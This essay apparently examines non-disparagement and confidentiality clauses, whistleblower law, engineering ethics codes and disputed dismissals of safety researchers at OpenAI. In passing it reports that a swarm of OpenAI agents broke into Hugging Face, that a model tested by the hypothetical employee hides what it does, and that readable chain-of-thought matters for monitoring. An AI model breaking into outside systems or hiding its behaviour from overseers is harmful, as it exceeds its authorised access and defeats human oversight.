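Non-disparagement clauses also make silence misleading. Suppose 100 researchers leave a company and 30 of them have serious concerns about safety. If everyone is free to speak and 20 of the worried researchers do, 10 of the 80 who stay silent are worried, or 12.5%. If a clause keeps all 100 from criticising the company, 30% of those who stay silent are worried. People who don't know about the clause will find the silence more reassuring than they should, and a secrecy term like OpenAI's keeps the clause hidden from them.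 The clause also makes it harder for the other 70 researchers to vouch for the company, because praise is weak evidence when it comes from someone who has promised not to criticise.

Whether a company treats a departing employee fairly depends partly on what it offers her for signing. thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024, shortly before his first equity, worth close to $1 million, would have vested. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. thezvi notes that the company was at least offering Aschenbrenner something he did not already have, but still thinks allowing such deals is terrible policy. An employee who signs for a generous payment can't complain that the company coerced her, but the public hears no more from her than if she had signed under threat.

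### When a confidentiality clause has the same effect

A company that drops its non-disparagement clause can still prevent most criticism if it defines confidential information broadly enough. The release that OpenAI used in 2024 counted policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and "philosophies" as proprietary information. Former staff promised never to disclose any of this, "or anything relating to it", without the chief operating officer's written consent.

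Under such a clause, Ana could probably still say that she no longer trusts the leadership on safety, but the reporter will ask why. She would reveal staffing if she answered that the company moved half its testers to another project, or a practice if she answered that managers routinely approve a release before the tests are finished. She is left with an opinion that she can't support without breaching the clause, and the company can dismiss it as vague.

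A confidentiality clause has much the same effect as a non-disparagement clause if the company waives it for praise and enforces it against criticism. Its wording covers good news as well as bad, but the company decides when to consent to disclosure. It can let one researcher tell a conference that a new safeguard works well and refuse to let another describe the cases in which it failed.

Aschenbrenner's case may show how much a broad confidentiality clause can cover. He says the official reason for his firing was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. When he asked what the leak was, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He said his team had already stated this aim in public. This is only his side, and he may have left something out. But if he is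 right, an employee can break such a clause with a sentence that tells outsiders nothing new.

A narrower clause would list what the company needs to protect, such as model weights, training methods, security measures and customer data, and would exclude opinions and general descriptions of risk. The company could fairly object that no list would be complete, because nobody can predict which details a thief would find useful. It could solve most of this problem by keeping a general clause for technical information and dropping words such as "practices" and "philosophies", which mainly describe how managers behave.

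### The legal limits

American law limits both kinds of clause, but it protects reports to officials far better than warnings to the public. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible breaches of securities law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. Misleading investors about a model's dangers could breach securities law, though releasing a dangerous model does not in itself do so.

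According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post story, whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements prevented staff from warning regulators.

The general release supports this complaint only in part. It expressly allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But it left the separate confidentiality agreement they had signed when they joined "in full force and effect", so even a careful reader could doubt whether the permission applied to that agreement too.

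The release also made former staff give up money they might recover through an agency's action. This matters because the SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because the company's separation agreements let employees report to the government but made them waive any award. It is arguable whether OpenAI's waiver covered SEC awards, since the SEC pays these itself and does not sue on the whistleblower's behalf.

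The rule is still in force, but Debevoise reports that the SEC has made enforcing it a lower priority under the current administration, and that the agency awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep decline. The firm still advises companies to check their severance agreements against the rule, partly because a future administration could bring cases over what companies do now.

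The National Labor Relations Board, which protects the right of most private-sector workers to act together over their working conditions, restricted both kinds of clause in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to eleven workers it was laying off if they agreed not to disparage it or disclose the agreement's terms. The board ruled that merely offering such broad clauses was unlawful. A federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly.

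Neither step overturned *McLaren Macomb*, but the ruling may not help many AI researchers. The law behind it excludes supervisors, so it would not protect the head of a safety team. The law also concerns working conditions, and a warning that a model could cause a blackout is not obviously about those.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, regulates exit agreements more directly. Since 2022, a separation agreement there may not prevent a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If the agreement has a non-disparagement clause, it must include a sentence stating this right, and the employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven days were close to this minimum. Its release preserved the freedom to talk about sexual harassment or abuse but lacked the broader sentence on unlawful acts.

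These California rules do little for an employee whose company endangers the public without breaking a law. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. Developers may not use contracts to stop employees who work on safety from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but the law does not extend this protection to reports to the press.

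The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act. So if Ana suspects that her company defrauded the power companies, she can show a prosecutor her logs even if they reveal how the model works. The immunity would not cover her if she posted the same logs online, or if she thought the company had behaved dangerously but lawfully. American law thus protects her more clearly when she hands an official a trade secret than when she tells a reporter that she no longer trusts the leadership.

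## When the duty of confidentiality gives way, and how much may be disclosed

An employee who is right to warn people that a model is dangerous may still be wrong to publish the document that proves it. Her promise of confidentiality covers many separate facts, and a reason to reveal one may not be a reason to reveal the rest. So she has to decide whether to speak, how much to say, and to whom.

### Five questions

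The decision is easier to make in parts:

1. How grave is the danger, and how likely?
2. Can the person she tells do anything about it?
3. Have safer routes failed, or would they be too slow?
4. How little information would be enough?
5. What harm would the disclosure itself do?

A strong answer to one question can partly make up for a weak answer to another. A grave danger can justify speaking out after only a hurried attempt to raise it internally, and very little danger can justify a remark that harms nobody. But no danger, however grave, justifies giving secrets to someone who can't use them or revealing more facts than the warning needs.

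Boot thinks going to the public raises more ethical questions than reporting to managers or a supervisory authority. Sometimes the people in most immediate danger are few enough to tell privately. If Ana tells only the power companies about her results, far fewer people learn her company's secrets than if she tells a newspaper. The press is a better choice when too many people are at risk to contact individually, or when only public pressure would make the company act.

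*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a useful proposal about how much employees may reveal when inspectors interview them to check that their side is keeping to an agreement. The two sides would settle the limits of protected whistleblowing in advance. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms and give the inspectors enough to investigate further, but they could share models, data or code only through technology that preserves confidentiality. Although the setting is different, an employee who warns outsiders can follow much the same rule by describing the danger and telling them where to look, without handing over files.

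### What the engineering and computing codes require

Engineers faced this conflict long before there were AI companies. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount" the safety of the public. It also forbids them to reveal an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. For example, if someone overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers life or property, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

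An opinion by NSPE's ethics board shows how the exception works. Tenants were suing their landlord over repairs, and the landlord's lawyer hired an engineer to inspect the building. The engineer found structural defects that he considered an immediate threat to the tenants, who knew nothing about them. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he did. The board held that his silence was unethical and that he should have told both the tenants and the public authorities.

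The board contrasted this with an earlier case, in which an engineer inspected a house for prospective buyers, found only minor faults, and sent a copy of his report to the estate agent. The buyers objected that this weakened their bargaining position, and the board agreed with them, even though the engineer had meant no harm. The board upheld confidentiality in that case, where only money was at stake, but not where the tenants' lives were in danger.

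Many warnings about AI fall between these cases. In another opinion, NSPE's board distinguished possible improprieties from "a probable or imminent danger to the public health and safety". A 3% chance that a model will cause a long blackout is more serious than an impropriety, but the blackout is not probable, so it is unclear whether the board would tell Ana to speak.

The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which it wrote with another computing society in the 1990s, sets a lower threshold for software engineers. They must disclose to appropriate people or authorities any "actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe their software poses, and a 3% chance of a blackout is clearly a potential danger. The code requires them to keep information private only where doing so is consistent with the law and the public interest.

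The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) is stricter about who may receive confidential information. Its members may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", and only if it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's own rules or ACM's code. Carelessly endangering people breaches the code, so the exception also covers legal dangers. ACM also says whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act on a risk, but warns that misguided reports can themselves cause harm.

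None of these codes directs an employee to go to the press. Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, concedes that the term "appropriate authorities" is too vague to show engineers where to report. Schwartz, who was NSPE's general counsel, adds that an engineer has generally met her obligation once she has told the authorities, even if they do nothing. This limits her professional obligation, but it doesn't show that doing more would be wrong. If a city inspector ignored a report that a building might collapse, hardly anyone would blame the engineer for then calling a local newspaper.

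### Whether the codes bind AI researchers

In the apartment case, NSPE's board reasoned that the engineer had a duty because engineers understand technical dangers better than the public does and because the state has licensed them to practise. The first reason applies fully to Ana, who knows more about her model than any outsider, but the second doesn't, because AI researchers need no licence.

AI researchers' lack of a licence matters most in practice, because it leaves them without two options that licensed engineers have. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe plan can tell her manager that she could lose the right to work if she approved it. She can also report a colleague's misconduct to a state licensing board, as an engineer did by anonymous letter in NSPE's *Duty To Report Violation*.

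AI researchers do have a code. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted ACM's code for "AI professionals" and kept its provisions on confidentiality and whistleblowing almost word for word. Under one provision, which is directly relevant to people who test models, AI professionals are in a position of trust and owe objective evaluations to the public as well as to their employers. But people can work at a frontier AI company without joining a professional society, and ACM's sanctions depend on membership.

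A code can be useful even if nobody can enforce it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes this point about mathematicians, who also lack an association that could discipline them. A code can also change what an employee promises. The IEEE Computer Society wants software engineers to make sure their employers know about their commitment to its code and what follows from it. If Ana told her company about this commitment before she signed its confidentiality agreement, the company could not reasonably have expected her to keep quiet about a danger to the public.

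Some people want to go further and license the profession. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products and should risk losing their livelihood if their work falls below a minimum standard of care. In an interview with Fordham, her university, she suggested that a professional board could rule that some findings belong in the public domain even though companies treat them as confidential. NSPE also wants to apply engineering licensure standards to people whose AI systems directly affect public safety. In a British survey for BCS, a professional body for computing, 82% of respondents thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards.

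With a professional board, Ana could ask someone other than her managers. But as Sharma acknowledges, the legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineering is ready for professional standards, because the field is new and its members disagree about good practice. Ana's dispute with the head of testing is an example. If no accepted standard required realistic test tasks, a board would have had little basis for ruling against either of them.

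### The order of recipients in the open letter

The fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lets employees go to the public only if no adequate anonymous process exists or the process has failed. According to thezvi, the purpose was to get companies to create such a process, and he doubts they would do so if there were no consequences for not having one. The freedom to go public gives them a reason, because a company can protect its secrets by building a process good enough that employees have to use it.

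Neither the company nor the individual employee should be the sole judge of whether the process is adequate, because the company would approve its own hotline and an employee who expects an unwelcome answer could reject any process. The best way to avoid both problems is to agree in advance on features that anyone can check. The letter's signatories named verifiable anonymity and access to outside bodies as well as the board. They should have added a deadline, because an answer that arrives after the release is useless, and access to the evidence, because an outside body can't tell whether Ana is right without seeing her logs.

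An employee would then need a special reason to bypass a process with all four features, for instance that people would be hurt before the deadline. If the process lacked any of them, she could bypass it without proving that the company had acted in bad faith.

The employee still has to apply these tests herself at the time, but others can review her decision afterwards. Similarly, a passer-by who sees a child in a hot, locked car has to decide on the spot whether to break the window, and the owner can later ask whether he had good grounds. The IEEE Computer Society has a comparable rule that software engineers should first raise serious breaches of its code with the people involved, unless this would be "impossible, counter-productive or dangerous".

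It is harder to say when a process has "failed". A committee that loses Ana's report has failed, but a board that reads it carefully and disagrees with her may have done its job. What she may do next depends on why the board disagreed.

An independent expert might have repeated her test at their request and found that she had scored the rewritten tasks too harshly and that the true rate was 6%. That finding would give her a strong reason to doubt her result. If she still thinks the expert is wrong, she can take the dispute to the regulator or the independent organisation. If that body also sides with the board, she should keep the results confidential, though she may still say publicly that she disagrees with the release.

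The directors might instead accept Ana's figure of 25% and decide that the release is worth the risk. Further tests could not settle this disagreement, since everyone agrees on the facts. The directors may take risks with the company's money, but they have no authority to accept the risk of a blackout for the households that would suffer it. If no regulator or independent body can act in time, Ana may reveal that the company knows about the risk and has chosen to impose it.

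A company can also agree with a critic and then do little. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. This is hard to call a failure of process, because Altman could say he was moving as fast as he thought wise. An employee can avoid this uncertainty by asking for something definite, such as a new test before the release date, so that both sides can see whether it happened.

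### Four disclosures, from an opinion to a document

Suppose Ana's model goes on sale in a week. She still works at the company and has signed only its usual confidentiality agreement. The head of testing has dismissed her results, the safety committee has refused to look at them, and no director has replied. The company had publicly promised that the committee would examine any serious safety concern before a release. Ana is considering what to tell a reporter.

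As before, a long blackout would cost households $5 billion and has a 3% chance of happening if she says nothing. The table uses invented figures for four disclosures. Each row shows only what that disclosure adds if she has already made the ones above it.

| What Ana discloses | Chance of a long blackout afterwards | Added benefit to households | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her opinion that the release is unsafe | 2.9% | $5 million | None |
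| That the committee refused to examine her concern | 2.5% | $20 million | $2 million |
| A summary of her results | 1.2% | $65 million | $8 million |
| The full test document | 1.0% | $10 million | $20 million |

The harm in the middle rows is mostly delayed sales. Disclosing the document does further damage because competitors could copy the test, and people who want the model to misbehave could study how it hides what it does. Developers could also train later models on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test much less informative about those models.

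Ana should disclose the summary but not the document. Disclosing both would bring households $100 million in benefits and do $30 million of harm, but the document accounts for $20 million of the harm and only $10 million of the benefits. Someone who asks only whether the whole disclosure does more good than harm will often reveal too much. Because Ana also made a promise, the benefit of disclosing each confidential fact should clearly exceed the harm.

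Almost every position, including Achiam's, allows Ana to say she thinks the release is unsafe. NSPE lets engineers express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. De George would have wanted her to raise her concern within the company first, which she has done. On Davis's theory, though, stating her opinion is not enough, because customers would still be relying on her 5% figure.

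Achiam would object to an employee disclosing the broken commitment, because what the committee did is confidential. But the company's case for secrecy is weak because it invited the public to rely on its promise. In a thread that thezvi reproduces, Hilton argued that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that outsiders have no good way to check whether the companies keep them. For example, a company might give its safety team too little time to carry out the tests it had promised.

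People who base the right to warn on accountability would allow this disclosure even if the model posed no danger. De George would not, because a broken promise that endangers nobody is not a serious harm. The ACM's exception covers evidence that an organisation has broken its own rules, but under it Ana would go to an authority instead of a reporter.

Ana could disclose a summary of the results, giving the failure rates from the official test and from her rewritten tasks. De George would permit this, since the danger is serious and she has tried the company's channels. Davis would require it, because it corrects the false impression that her own work created. The letter's fourth principle would protect her, because the other processes have failed and the summary contains little unnecessary information. Achiam would object, but his warning that disclosures can be dangerous hardly applies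 to two failure rates.

An employee can often protect both public safety and confidentiality by summarizing a danger and withholding the report that describes it. NSPE's board wrote that engineers need to maintain both. It was considering a court-approved settlement that forbade an engineer to reveal a report with important findings about building materials.

Hardly any of these positions supports publishing the full document. De George required an employee to have documented evidence before she had a duty to warn, but she can show it to an impartial expert without publishing it. On Davis's theory, the summary has already ended her complicity. The letter's signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

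The answer could change if the company denied her figures and no trustworthy outside body could check them. If the power companies then doubted her summary, the summary might lower the chance of a blackout only to 2.3%. Publishing the whole document would lower it to 1%, a benefit of $65 million against $20 million of harm. Even then, Ana should first consider publishing only the pages that prove the two rates, without the tasks or her colleagues' names.

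### Former employees and people who resign to speak

Leaving a company does not end the duty of confidentiality. NSPE's code protects the secrets of "any present or former client or employer", and Ana's promise to her company doesn't depend on her still working there. The five questions therefore apply to former employees too, though some of the answers change.

A former employee's knowledge goes out of date. If Ana left in March and the company fixed the model in May, a warning in July that the model fails a quarter of its tasks would mislead people. NSPE requires engineers to date their reports to show when the information was current, and Ana should likewise tell a reporter the date of hers. Some safer routes may also be closed to her. If a company's hotline accepts reports only from current staff, a former employee can't be expected to use it first.

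Employees who plan to resign and speak out would find it hard to justify copying everything they can access before they leave, because most of the files will turn out to be irrelevant, and a thief could steal them more easily from a home computer than from the company. If Ana fears that the company will delete her logs, she should preserve only those logs and give them to a body that can keep them safe.

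The codes give limited support to the view that an employee should resign before criticising her company in public. Neither the NSPE code nor the IEEE Computer Society code makes resignation a condition of speaking. If an employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, NSPE requires engineers to notify the authorities and withdraw from the project, but not to leave their jobs. The IEEE Computer Society goes somewhat further and tells software engineers to avoid associating with organisations that conflict with its code.

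Resigning has some advantages for an employee who wants to warn the public. It ends the awkwardness of taking a salary from a company while criticizing it in the press, and her colleagues no longer have to wonder what they can say in front of her. It is also evidence that she is sincere, since few people give up a good job over a danger they have made up. Kokotajlo resigned and then spoke without revealing confidential details, which made it difficult to accuse him of greed or carelessness.

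Ana's test results are equally good evidence whether or not she still works at the company. If only people who had resigned could speak, those who could not afford to leave would have to stay silent, and with each warning the company would lose someone who might notice the next danger. If Ana resigned, she would also lose the access she needs to see whether the company has fixed the model. Neel Nanda signed the open letter while working at Google DeepMind, but he explained that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, so his example shows only that someone could take a general position without leaving.

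The reason to resign is stronger for someone whose job is to speak for the company. A head of communications can't tell reporters both that a model is safe and that it isn't. Ana's job is to find out how the model behaves, and telling people what she found doesn't conflict with that job in the same way. If she decides to resign, she should usually ask the board for a new test first, because the directors may listen more readily to an employee than to someone who has just left.

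## Do internal channels work, and are employees punished for using them?

De George and the open letter's signatories both want employees to try the company's own channels before going to the press, though the signatories ask this only when those channels are adequate. This is good advice if managers act on reports and don't punish the people who make them. If managers ignore reports and punish employees for making them, reporting internally mainly identifies an employee as someone to watch.

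Evidence from frontier AI companies is scarce and consists mostly of interviews, the companies' own policies and a few dismissals that the employer and the employee explain differently. Other industries have a longer record.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

The most systematic evidence comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reviewing interviews and press reports, and recorded 58 details, such as whom the whistleblower told first and what happened to her career.

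| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Whistleblower lost the job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblower received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
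| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

Cases the sources left unclear count as "no" in the lower figure and "yes" in the higher one.

Half of these people first raised their concerns internally, and nearly all eventually took them outside. But a sample of famous cases can't show that internal channels rarely work. Suppose 1,000 employees report dangers to their managers, who fix 900 of them. Journalists never hear about those 900. Of the other 100 employees, 20 go to the press and five become famous. A study of those five would find that internal channels failed every time, even though they worked for 900 of the 1,000 employees.

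Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and that it favours well-known cases. Retaliation probably helps a case become well known, because it makes a good news story, so the sample may overstate how often whistleblowers in general face retaliation. On the other hand, it omits people whose employers frightened them into silence. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, its retaliation count would fit a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The count also combines people punished for reporting internally with people punished only after going public.

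Beri and Baker found that whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients as time goes on, and they cite an earlier study, without their bias towards famous cases, that found the same. This suggests that many whistleblowers don't get a satisfactory answer internally, though it doesn't show how many others do.

At least 43% of the whistleblowers worried about retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. They spoke up anyway, but colleagues with stronger fears or doubts may have stayed silent. A company that promises not to punish anyone addresses only the worry about retaliation. If Ana expects the safety committee to file her memo unread, she has little reason to send it, even if her job is safe.

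### What staff know about their channels

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies. According to its appeal *Call on AI companies*, many of them don't know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

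AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and people who agree to talk to such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews don't show how common these views are. They do show what kind of retaliation to look for. A manager who resents an employee's report can give her a dull project or leave her out of the next launch meeting, and she may never be sure why. Counting dismissals would miss this. But an employee can also fear such treatment at a company that has never retaliated this way.

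A survey could produce better figures. AIWI designed an anonymous one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors without identifying respondents, AIWI included trivial questions that only someone working at these companies could answer. But people with a grievance are still more likely to respond. Until a survey of this kind reports how many people it asked and how many replied, we can only guess whether most staff trust their channels or only a minority do.

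### What the companies have published

Five of the six companies AIWI appealed to had not published their whistleblowing policies at the time, according to *Call on AI companies*. The exception was presumably OpenAI, which had published its policy in October 2024.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found OpenAI's policy too general about how the company would protect people. It also objected that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute. This is a conflict of interest. If an employee tells a company lawyer that the safety report misleads customers, the lawyer's professional duty is to limit the company's liability, and the best way to do that may be to keep anything more from being written down. OpenAI's 2026 policy covers more, and AIWI praised it, but broader coverage doesn't remove this conflict if reports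 still go to the legal team.

Some companies seem to offer staff more than one route, according to their answers to a questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). At least two said that staff could go to an independent third party, and at least three said that staff could go directly to a public authority. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also asked whether former employees had fewer channels or weaker protection than current ones. This matters because former staff have been prominent in public warnings.

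A published policy shows what a company has promised, but little about whether it keeps the promise. AIWI limits its ratings to how open a company is about its system. They don't assess the quality of the protections or whether the company has retaliated in the past.

Outsiders would need data on a channel's results to judge whether it works. A company could publish how many reports it received in a year, how many it upheld, how long each took and what happened to the people who made them. Suppose 40 employees raise concerns and 12 of them (30%) have left a year later, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. Some of the 12 may have resigned in disappointment rather than been pushed out, but either would be a bad sign. According to AIWI, organisations in other fields often publish such figures. A company could do so without naming anyone or revealing secrets.

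The other evidence about results comes from known cases. AIWI compared six named technology whistleblowers, all of whom tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed. One was Timnit Gebru. By AIWI's account, Google pushed her out after executives blocked publication of her research on AI ethics. These six cases became known because the whistleblowers went outside, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 30 cases.

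### Two dismissals with two explanations each

A dismissal is retaliation if the company would have kept the employee had she never raised her concern. So an employee who broke a rule can still be a victim of retaliation, if the company would have kept a colleague who broke the same rule but raised no concern.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his own case fits this pattern. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner's alleged leak was the planning document he had sent to outside researchers, three of them according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He called the document benign.

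Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had another reason for dismissing him. He had written a memo warning that the company needed to better protect its model weights and technical secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones, and he gave it to the board after a serious security incident. According to thezvi's summary of his account, HR then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says that when OpenAI later dismissed him, someone told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo.

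If that is true, OpenAI punished him for using its highest internal channel. The board exists partly to hear things managers would rather keep from it. But the evidence is one man's report of a conversation. thezvi had seen no denial from OpenAI, though this is weak evidence because companies seldom discuss why they dismissed someone.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on grounds of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

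She lost her job after objecting, but that is weak evidence of retaliation. Objecting to products is part of a safety executive's job, so nearly any dismissal of one will follow an objection. OpenAI's explanation is also hard to check, because the evidence would be a colleague's private complaint, and he may have good reason to keep it out of the press.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed them on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping a model's "chain of thought" readable. This is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. People who investigate misbehaviour read it to see what the model was trying to do. In summer 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that would write out much less of this reasoning.

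METR became involved because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its records of the attack, and made Korbak their technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished in full as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. The head of safety research wanted to keep the company's designs from METR, and Korbak argued that METR would get too little access.

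On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused". Within weeks the company opened an inquiry into the leak. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, Balesni says, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had used automatic deletion for their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at two o'clock and dismissed them.

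The three say they were given different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email was not in itself the problem.

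A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny that they were The Information's source and argue that they had no motive, since the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They write that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had checked with his managers. By their account, Wang had needed access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to end that access. When she later opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

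The letter also urged OpenAI to let outside auditors in, keep its models' reasoning readable and clarify how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it agreed about auditors and readable reasoning, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the same statement, printed by The Indian Express (2026), the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not said publicly what the breach was. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

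### What outsiders can't establish about the October dismissals

Many commentators sided with the researchers. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who urges AI company staff to object more loudly, thought the reasons given were probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an inquiry into one leak can find different breaches by different people, and a company dismissing three colleagues would naturally see them all at once so that none could warn the others.

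OpenAI's refusal to give details is more troubling. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which usually protects the employee. But these employees have published their own accounts, and Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them directly. Telling an employee in writing what she did wrong doesn't violate her privacy. The real reason may be that lawyers often advise companies to write as little as possible when a lawsuit is likely, but without details the three can't answer the charge.

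OpenAI also has points in its favour. Its model designs are valuable secrets, and Anthropic excluded model architectures from what its own staff could share with METR, even though it gave METR access much like an employee's. Disappearing messages are consistent with either side's account. Korbak calls them basic good practice in Silicon Valley, and safety researchers have reason to fear hackers. But once the messages are deleted, the researchers can't use them to prove to OpenAI that no secret got out.

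Both sides could also be sincere, if OpenAI mistakenly believed it had caught leakers. Balesni said that part of him hoped the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Outsiders don't know who spoke to The Information, which facts OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, or what its rules on outside contacts were in August. The researchers admit that the company was working out policies for the METR investigation as it went along. This makes OpenAI's claim that they broke "clear policies" harder to believe, but it also means that they sometimes relied on their own judgement about what was allowed.

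The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treats people who do the same things without raising concerns. For example, we don't know whether it would have dismissed a salesman for using disappearing messages with a contractor or told him to stop. An independent reviewer could examine the rules, the surviving messages and a few comparable cases, and report a conclusion without publishing any secrets.

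Even if the dismissals were justified, the way OpenAI handled them may have damaged a channel that the open letter's signatories wanted every company to have. OpenAI had invited METR in, and Korbak's job was to talk to it. A colleague who takes over that job doesn't know which conversation led to his dismissal, so the safest thing for her is to say less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but it is what one would expect when employees know that colleagues were dismissed but don't know what they did wrong.

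Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the Fortune commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complained that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. All three help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier lab, and as advocates they assume the worst about a disputed case. A company can fairly share some information through an approved route and punish an employee who shares other information outside it, as long as she can tell the two kinds of information apart.

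The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR has not clearly come true. Later in October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The Chinese site ITHome reported in *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密* that nearly half of the final report was blacked out.

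### Staff who speak openly

While these disputes went on, AI company staff were publicly raising alarms under their own names. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees.

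Some employees went further on their own. Before his dismissal, Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that some researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity.

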